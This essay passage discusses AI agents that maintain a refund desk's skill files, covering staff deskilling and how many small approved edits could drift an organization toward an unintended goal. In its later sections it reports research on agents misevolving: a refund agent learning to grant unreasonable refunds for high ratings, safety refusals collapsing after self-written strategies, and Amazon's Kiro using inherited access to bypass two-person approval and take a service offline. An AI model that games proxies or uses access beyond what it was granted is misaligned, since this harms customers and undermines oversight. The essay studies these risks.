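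A skill file could have the same kind of gap. Suppose the carrier's drivers have always asked customers to check fragile parcels at the door, and nobody at the refund desk knows. The shop switches to a carrier whose drivers don't ask, and damage claims double although the file hasn't changed. An agent could notice the increase in the log at once, but someone would have to look outside the log to explain it, perhaps by riding along in a van.

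### Know-how that spreads and skills worth losing

AI can also give people know-how that would otherwise take them months to learn. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, using data on which had gone well and which workers performed best. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

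The assistant probably spread habits that the best workers had never written down. The workers seem to have learned from it, because when a technical fault stopped it working, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The opposite happened at the accounting firm. One reason for the difference may be that the support workers still talked to every customer and chose whether to use each suggestion.

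The result is encouraging for the refund desk. If an agent used Dana's decisions to write a good note on recognizing honest claims, the note could help a new colleague in the first week. But the assistant depended on people whose skill came from doing the work. If everyone at the desk learns from the agent's notes and few people handle claims, the shop will have fewer new examples of skilled judgment to draw on.

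Some skills are not worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive writing and changing gears by hand, and note that maintaining an outdated skill takes time that people could spend learning a better one. The refund desk's staff could do without knowing how to add 30 days to a date, and might instead become good at designing tests for new rules or investigating why claims have increased. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see the loss of a skill as a problem when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand well enough.

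### What staff still need to know

A person can notice a bad procedure only by comparing it with something else. At the refund desk, someone has to be able to read a customer's messages and decide what the shop should do before looking at the file. If the file's answer is different, either the person or the file is wrong, and the shop can find out which.

To check the file, the staff also need to know enough about things outside it, such as consumer law, how parcels get damaged, and what customers will put up with. The accountants had stopped following changes in tax law because their software did it for them, so they had nothing to check its reports against.

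Finally, someone has to be able to repair the file. *SkillLens* (2026), which tests a tool for developers who maintain agents' skill files, divides this job into three parts: tracing an error to the file that caused it, using individual cases to reconstruct what happened, and changing the file and checking the effect over several runs. An agent can help with all three, but if the same agent finds the error, explains it and tests its own repair, the staff have no independent way to know whether it was right.

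Not everyone needs all of this knowledge, but the accounting firm relied on one trained person, who left. A desk of four people would be safer with two of them trained.

### Practice without AI and drafting by people

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Doing some of the work without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors already did almost half of their examinations that way, and if AI caused the decline, this did not prevent it. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' thinking skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation, so what people do while the AI is on could matter as much as the time they spend without it.

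The refund desk could combine the two. Once a month, each member of staff might decide 20 new claims without seeing the agent's decisions, then compare their decisions with the agent's and discuss the differences. At two minutes a claim, deciding them would take 40 minutes. The exercise gives people practice and may also reveal mistakes in the file.

It would also show whether their judgment was getting worse, if the comparison were fair. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The pilot could not show that AI caused the gap, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. The shop should use the same mix of claims each month and have two people settle the disputed ones without knowing who made which decision.

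The case for having people draft procedures rests mostly on Zollo and Winter's argument and the experience of firms. AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP02 Build agents to mirror your organizational skills and competencies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises companies to have their experts document a process before building an agent for it. It calls this exercise "the first return on investment" because documenting the process encourages the experts to work consistently. It also warns that if the document describes the wrong version of the work, every run of the agent will reinforce the mistake. AWS sells agent tools and provides no data to support this advice.

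Zollo and Winter's hypotheses suggest that people's drafting time would do the most good on rules for rare and varied cases, which give people little practice and agents few examples. Frequent, similar cases teach people through repetition, if people still handle them, and agents can write good rules for them from a large log. If 10 of the file's 40 rules cover rare and varied cases and staff spend two hours a year on each, the work takes 20 hours a year. Dana and a colleague could write the recall rule together, and the agent could then check it against the rest of the file and improve the wording.

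When an agent writes the first draft, it could interview the staff beforehand. If it had asked Dana why she paid for the teapot, she would have had to put her reasons into words, a step Zollo and Winter call articulation. The agent would also have learned about the depot. Staff would find such questions a nuisance after every case, but the agent could ask only about decisions that go against the file.

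A larger company could test whether staff are better at spotting harmful changes in procedures they wrote themselves. It would choose 40 procedures of similar difficulty and have staff write a random half while agents write the rest. The same people would then use and review all 40. Three months later, the company would show them a copy of each procedure with one harmful change in it and count how many changes they found in each half. If they found clearly more in the procedures they had written, the company would know that drafting was worth some of their time.

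## Whether small approved changes can add up to an unintended goal

A person who can spot one harmful change in a procedure may still miss a harm spread over 200 small changes. If those changes all push the refund desk in the same direction, the desk could end up serving a purpose nobody at the shop chose. Nobody appears to have followed an organization with agent-written procedures for long enough to see whether this happens. The case that it does consists of a step-by-step argument, some history of human organizations, and experiments on single agents.

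### What it means for an organization to have a goal

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Herbert Simon noted that a decision at work usually has to satisfy many requirements at once. A refund procedure, for example, has to be legal, cheap to run, quick enough to keep customers and strict enough to deter fraud. People may single out one requirement, such as speed, and call it the goal. Simon considered that choice largely arbitrary. The fastest refund procedure that costs under $3 a case may also be the cheapest one that takes under two days. He argued that the whole set of requirements is better seen as the goal.

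Simon also noticed that some constraints guide the search for options, while others only rule options out. An agent that looks for faster ways to close cases and then checks them for fraud will propose different edits from one that looks for ways to catch fraud and then checks how long they take. This is true even if every edit has to pass both checks.

Linder and Foss (2018), in *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals*, explain that Simon broke organizational goals down into constraints on people in their roles, and that these constraints are only indirectly related to people's reasons for taking the job. Dana may want to help honest customers and the finance manager may want a promotion, but both work within the shop's limits on refunds. An organization can therefore pursue a goal that none of its members personally wants.

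Charles Perrow distinguished official goals from operative goals in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961). Official goals are the general purposes an organization announces in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Operative goals are the ends its actual decisions and spending serve, whatever its stated goals. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, points out that official goals usually offend nobody because they leave out where the money will come from and what will have to be given up. The kitchenware shop may say it looks after every customer. Its operative goals become visible in the week before Christmas, when the staff have time to answer customers or check returns, but not both.

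### Side effects, bad targets and hidden aims

An unintended goal is an operative goal that nobody in charge chose. Unlike a side effect, it is something the organization makes other decisions to achieve. Suppose fewer and fewer of a shop's customers reach staff, and someone proposes a cheap callback button that would settle difficult cases faster. The fall in contact was only a side effect if the shop adopts the button, but avoiding contact has become an operative goal if the shop rejects the button because it would increase contact with staff.

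A single badly chosen target can also distort an organization, but it is easier to trace than a distortion that comes from 200 separate edits, where there may be no single edit to blame. Kerr describes an insurance company that measured its claims staff's accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid customers usually kept quiet. The company also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, which discouraged staff from writing to doctors for details. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" A manager who understood this could have fixed much of it by checking a sample of payments.

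Small approved changes could add up to an unintended goal even if every agent is honest about every edit it proposes. Investigators would then find nothing wrong with the agents' motives, which makes this a different problem from an agent with a hidden aim.

It can be hard to establish that a goal was unintended. Kerr warns that people who set rewards sometimes get exactly the behavior they wanted, whatever they say in public. If the shop's owner privately hoped to reduce the staff from four to two, a fall in customer contact may have been intended but not declared.

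### From 40% to 5% in 200 steps

The argument that approved changes can produce an unintended goal has five premises:

1. The shop judges each change alone, using a proxy measure (a measurable quantity used in place of the thing actually wanted).
2. The side effects of the changes mostly lean the same way.
3. Approved changes stay in force.
4. Nobody evaluates the sum of the changes.
5. The sum begins to steer other decisions.

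Without the last premise, the result would be a large side effect rather than a goal.

At the refund desk, the proxy for good service could be the time it takes to close a case. Suppose that 40% of customers with a refund request exchange at least one message with a member of staff, and that these cases take longer than the ones agents handle alone. The maintaining agent proposes to put the link to the staff below the help text, then to ask one more question before transferring a customer, then to close a case after a day without a reply. Each edit saves time and cuts the share of customers who reach a person by 1% of its current value. The first edit lowers the share from 40% to 39.6%. After 200 such edits, it is 40% × 0.99^200, or about 5%.

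The table shows how many cases the shop would need under the original file and under the edited one to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Approved changes | Share of customers who reach a person | Cases needed under each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 235,000 |
| 10 | 36.2% | 2,500 |
| 50 | 24.2% | 130 |
| 100 | 14.6% | 45 |
| 200 | 5.4% | 20 |

At 100 cases a day, a trial would take almost 13 years to detect the effect of one small change, but less than a day to detect the combined effect of 200.

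These figures are invented, and the process they illustrate works best with edits that clearly improve the proxy and only slightly harm something else. If an edit's time savings were as small as its reduction in contact, the approval test would usually miss both, and the edit would pass only by luck.

Salesforce judges edits with several tests, and many firms have a person read each edit. These extra checks help when an edit does visible damage. But adding customer contact to the shop's approval test would not catch a fall in contact from 40% to 39.6%, and a careful reader could reasonably agree that one more question before a transfer does no harm. If the shop instead rejected every edit after which contact appeared to fall at all, it would reject about half of the edits that had no effect on contact, by chance alone.

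### Whether the side effects cancel out

Some edits will make it easier to reach a person, which could offset the ones that make it harder. If each of the 200 changes were equally likely to raise or lower the share by 1% of its value, the final share would be between about 35% and 46% roughly two thirds of the time. The drift would be small and nobody could predict its direction. But with a moderate imbalance, such as 120 changes that lower the share and 80 that raise it, the share falls to about 27%.

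The result therefore depends largely on whether something biases the side effects in one direction. The approval test can do this even if the agent's drafts are balanced. Conversations with staff take time, so edits that lead to fewer of them tend to close cases faster and pass more often. The same is true of edits that cut out other slow steps, such as asking for a photograph, checking a recall list or rereading a long message.

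Missing complaints can also bias the results, as they did at Kerr's insurance company. A customer who gives up trying to reach a member of staff may stop replying, which appears in the log as a case that closed quickly, whereas a customer who waits two hours for Dana may write an angry review. An agent that learns from this record will find much evidence against transfers and little in favor of them.

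However, the direction of the side effects depends on the proxy used to approve edits. If the shop approved edits by whether customers' problems stayed solved a month later, contact with staff would count in an edit's favor whenever it helped. The side effects could then cancel out or even add up to more contact. Errors in this measure would still accumulate, but there is less reason to expect them to cause harm.

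### Who would push back

The share can reach 5% only if the changes last. Chakrabarti's evidence suggests that many do, although a rewrite can remove many at once. If every new edit gave each earlier one a 1% chance of disappearing, about 87 of the first 200 edits would still be in force after the 200th, and the share would be about 17%. With further edits, the share would level off near 15%, because each new edit would, on average, replace an old one. Turnover can therefore limit the drift even if nobody notices a problem.

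Organizations also react to disappointing results. Greve (2023), in *Structuring the situation*, reviews research on what happens when performance falls below an aspiration level, the result that decision-makers consider good enough. Decision-makers then look for a solution, usually by changing what the organization does rather than by trying harder. Well over 200 studies support this account, including some that found that companies improve safety after accidents. This evidence is considerably stronger than any evidence that small changes lead to unintended goals.

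It applies less well to the refund desk for two reasons. First, most of the studies concern profitability, and a fall in contact with staff would probably raise the shop's profit at first, so the budget would encourage the drift. Second, aspiration levels adjust to past results and to what similar firms achieve. If the shop approves ten of these edits a month, the share of customers who reach a person falls each month by 9.6% of its previous value. A manager who reacts only to monthly falls of more than 10% will never react, although the share drops by almost seven eighths over 20 months. A manager with the same threshold who always compares the share with the original 40% would react in the second month.

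The space shuttle *Challenger* disaster shows how a standard can move this way when people are in charge. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings in their joints, and the design allowed for no damage to them. In 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one on the second shuttle flight. They analyzed the damage, concluded that enough safety margin remained and accepted the risk. They found more damage after later flights and again found reasons to accept it. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in unusually cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the advice. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

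Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Drawing on official records and interviews, she argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules for reviewing risks. Each time they accepted damage, that decision became part of the standard for the next flight. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on poor communication and flawed decisions by managers. Vaughan's account is good evidence that a series of formal approvals can lead to a risk that few people would have accepted at the start. But the approvals built up a tolerance of damage, which isn't a goal. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule came from goals that NASA's leaders and the government already had.

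The refund desk's staff would probably notice that they were talking to five customers a day instead of 40. But they might think the number had fallen because the agents had become better at solving problems. To find out, someone would have to check what happened to the other 35 customers, and, as at Moody's, there may be nobody whose job is to look at the combined effect of the changes.

Customers and competitors provide another check. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to firms that use AI. In words:

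change in the average = selection between firms + average selection within firms

Suppose two shops have the same number of customers, and 40% of customers at the first shop and 20% at the second can reach a person. The overall share is 30%. If a tenth of the second shop's customers move to the first, the overall share rises to 31%. But if edits in both shops also cut the 40% to 36% and the 20% to 18%, the overall share falls to 27.9%. In this example, competition helps customers, but not enough to offset the edits.

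Harré's framework is theoretical and doesn't show how fast either process runs in practice, so the balance could just as well go the other way. And if shares fell together at shops that use the same model, customers who wanted to talk to someone would have no better shop to go to.

### When a result becomes a purpose

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from a large side effect to a goal. Robert Merton described one way a side effect can become a goal in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organization needs reliable officials, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so. They can come to value the rules for their own sake, even when a rule defeats its purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, who piloted the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials held that Balchen did not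 qualify for US citizenship because the expedition had taken him out of the country during the five years of residence that the law required.

Merton's essay offers an explanation and a case rather than a measurement. The explanation relies on careers, habits and professional pride, which agents lack. But an agent could arrive at something similar through the text it reads. For example, an early version of the skill file might include an instruction to handle simple cases without transferring them so that staff have time for difficult ones. A later edit shortens this to "avoid unnecessary transfers", and another agent copies the line, without the reason for it, into a file about customer messages. The agent that maintains that file then looks for new ways to avoid transfers. In Simon's terms, avoiding transfers was once a limit on the options and has begun to guide the search for them.

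People can complete the process without noticing. With only five conversations a day, the shop might not replace two employees who leave. Transfers then cause long waits, so the maintaining agent has good evidence that transfers are bad for customers. The shop removes its phone number from the website because nobody is free to answer. A year later, someone proposes the callback button, and the manager turns it down because the desk can't handle the calls. By then the shop is making decisions to keep customers away from its staff, though each decision was reasonable at the time.

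The best evidence from human organizations that routine decisions can redirect a whole organization comes from the chipmaker Intel. *Fading Memories* (Burgelman, 1994) examines its exit from memory chips. These were Intel's first major business, and its leaders still thought of it as a memory company in the early 1980s. But Intel's rule for allocating factory capacity favored products with a higher profit margin per wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut. As Japanese competitors drove down memory prices, planners applying the rule gave more and more capacity to microprocessors. Andrew Grove, Intel's president at the time, later recalled that only one of its eight factories still made memory chips when its leaders decided to leave the business in 1985.

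The shift to microprocessors made Intel one of the most successful companies in the world. The rule also relied on a measure close to what Intel needed. Higher margins reflected what customers would pay for and where Intel could compete, while the time it takes to close a refund request is a much weaker sign of whether the customer received help. If a measure is close enough to what an organization needs, the organization may drift toward a better goal than its leaders would have chosen.

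Intel's case supports the claim that small decisions can change an operative goal before the official one changes. It provides weaker support for the rest of the argument, because people had chosen the capacity rule deliberately and the change came from applying that rule many times rather than from approving many edits to it. Burgelman also studied a famous exit after it had happened, so the case cannot show how often such rules lead a company to outcomes its leaders don't want.

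### Agents that went wrong without an attacker

The closest experimental evidence comes from agents that learn from their own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents become less safe when nobody is trying to corrupt them. In one experiment involving refunds, a customer-service agent saved its past actions and the customers' ratings in memory and consulted them in later conversations. The researchers simulated 100 rounds and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds.

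The agent's behavior stayed stable until round 60 and then became much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and so learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The experiment shows that an agent can replace its employer's purpose with a proxy after ordinary feedback. But the change came from one case rather than from 200 harmless steps slowly adding up. The timing may also be partly chance, since the experiment used one simulated run and ten test requests at a time.

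Shao and colleagues studied this kind of failure more systematically with 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. They wrote the agents' memories by hand to record that an easy shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, whereas none of the tested models behaved unsafely without the memories. The result shows how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent, but not how often such a record would arise at work, because the researchers wrote the records themselves.

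In another test, a coding agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given the strategies. The baseline agent had no notes, so some of the drop might come from the presence of a long text rather than from what the agent learned.

In the experiment closest to the argument about approved changes, Shao and colleagues used a program to search for better ways to organize a group of agents. The program kept changes based on how well the agents solved coding problems. After 20 rounds, refusals of harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow did not look dangerous. It had the agents produce three answers, then combined them or picked the best. That step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often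 the most harmful one. A reviewer would probably have approved the workflow, because the harm came from how its parts worked together on requests that the performance test did not include.

Shao and colleagues also tracked two models as they trained on tasks the models had made up themselves. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. This is the clearest example of many small losses adding up in the same direction. But the changes were to the models' numerical weights, which a shop can't read or restore line by line as it can a skill file.

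Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, the average rate of unsafe behavior in the shortcut cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Adding a safety reminder to the workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may resist misleading memories better.

Later results are mixed. The agents in *Practice Makes Unsafe* rarely caused later harm when they had learned only from innocent tasks, but Yu and colleagues' customer-service workflows became too strict through a series of reasonable steps. These experiments make it plausible that agents can drift without an attacker, but they don't show how often this typically happens.

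### From one agent to an organization

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from real use, drawn from two public databases. In 56 (8%), the agent's behavior drifted away from its intended role or from what its users wanted over repeated interactions. People were involved at each step in 43 of these cases, and the agent worked more independently in the other 13.

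In one of the 13, an agent based on Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to lower prices and give things away. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish and eventually went broke. Each concession was small compared with the final loss, but customers sought the concessions deliberately. Pressure from customers does not always correct a drift, because they push for what benefits them, which may not be what the organization needs.

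The same study counted 44 incidents in which permission granted for one purpose spread to others. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, although nobody had decided to remove the second approval. Kiro then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

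Wang and colleagues caution that their counts cover failures that became public and don't measure how common each kind is. Failures that an organization catches internally, or that nobody notices, rarely reach these databases. A slow change in a company's goals would be especially unlikely to appear, since it produces no single event for a journalist to report. We therefore can't tell from the 56 cases whether unintended goals are common.

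None of this evidence links a change in an agent's behavior to a change in an organization's goals. Shao and colleagues' refund agent changed its own behavior, but there was no manager to approve the change, no budget to adjust to it and no colleague to complain. An organization acquires a goal only when such people and systems begin to make decisions that serve that goal. They could stop the drift at any point, or make it much stronger than one agent's memory could. A researcher could investigate this by following several firms for two years and recording which proposals they rejected and why, along with changes in procedures, staffing and budgets.

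A larger version of the argument concerns whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI gradually replaces people in those roles, institutions could stop serving human interests even if no AI system tries to take power and each replacement makes sense locally. Critics object that people would still own companies and vote, and that AI systems that do what their users want could help them notice and correct the problem. The paper anticipates the first objection, arguing that ownership and votes may lose their force when institutions no longer need the people who hold them. This debate rests on theory and historical comparison, and it has little bearing on a single shop, which still faces courts, competitors and customers who can leave.

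### Comparing the whole library with an old version

The shop could test for accumulated effects by comparing its current skill library with a complete copy saved from, say, two years ago. It would randomly assign some new customers to agents that use the old copy. If ten customers a day went to the old version, the shop would have 130 cases in 13 days, enough to detect a fall in contact with staff from 40% to about 24%, even though no single edit would have produced a visible change. The FDA's guidance on medical devices also calls for a comparison with the original version.

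Replaying past cases would be cheaper and safer, but it can't show how many people give up looking for the link to the staff. The shop could start with a replay, fix anything dangerous in the old copy, and then run the live comparison. For example, it should add any missing recall rules before using the old copy with real customers.

The shop should test the model and the library separately. If it compares today's model and files with those from two years ago, it won't know which caused a difference. Running the old and current libraries on today's model isolates the effect of the files. Old files may work badly with a new model or refer to tools that no longer exist, so someone would need to make the minimum repairs and record them.

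Deciding what to measure is harder. If the comparison uses only the time to close a case, the new library will look excellent because the shop selected its edits to reduce that time. The comparison should include outcomes that played no part in approval, such as whether the customer could reach a person and whether the problem stayed solved. With 20 unrelated outcomes and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), so the shop should check any surprising result on new cases before acting on it.

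Some changes will be in things nobody thought to measure. To look for them, two staff members could read 30 pairs of cases without knowing which library produced each one, and describe how the two sets differ. They might notice that one set of replies never mentions a person by name, or always offers store credit first. This takes a few hours and depends on staff who still know what good service looks like.

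The difference may be acceptable, because the shop may have wanted fewer transfers or the old library may have wasted everyone's time. Dana and the manager would have to decide whether they would have approved the total change if someone had proposed it all at once. If not, undoing individual edits may be impractical because each contributed so little. The shop could instead require, for example, that at least 30% of customers can reach a person within an hour, and have the agent revise the library until it meets that requirement. The shop should then repeat the comparison against the same old copy, because switching to a newer copy each year would let the standard shift again.

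Even a well-run comparison covers only the library. It would show that customers rarely reach the staff, but not that the shop had left two jobs unfilled or turned down a callback button for that reason. To find out whether avoiding contact has become a goal, someone also has to read the rejected proposals. If the shop repeatedly turned down improvements for customers because they would have involved more contact with staff, the manager has reason to think it has.
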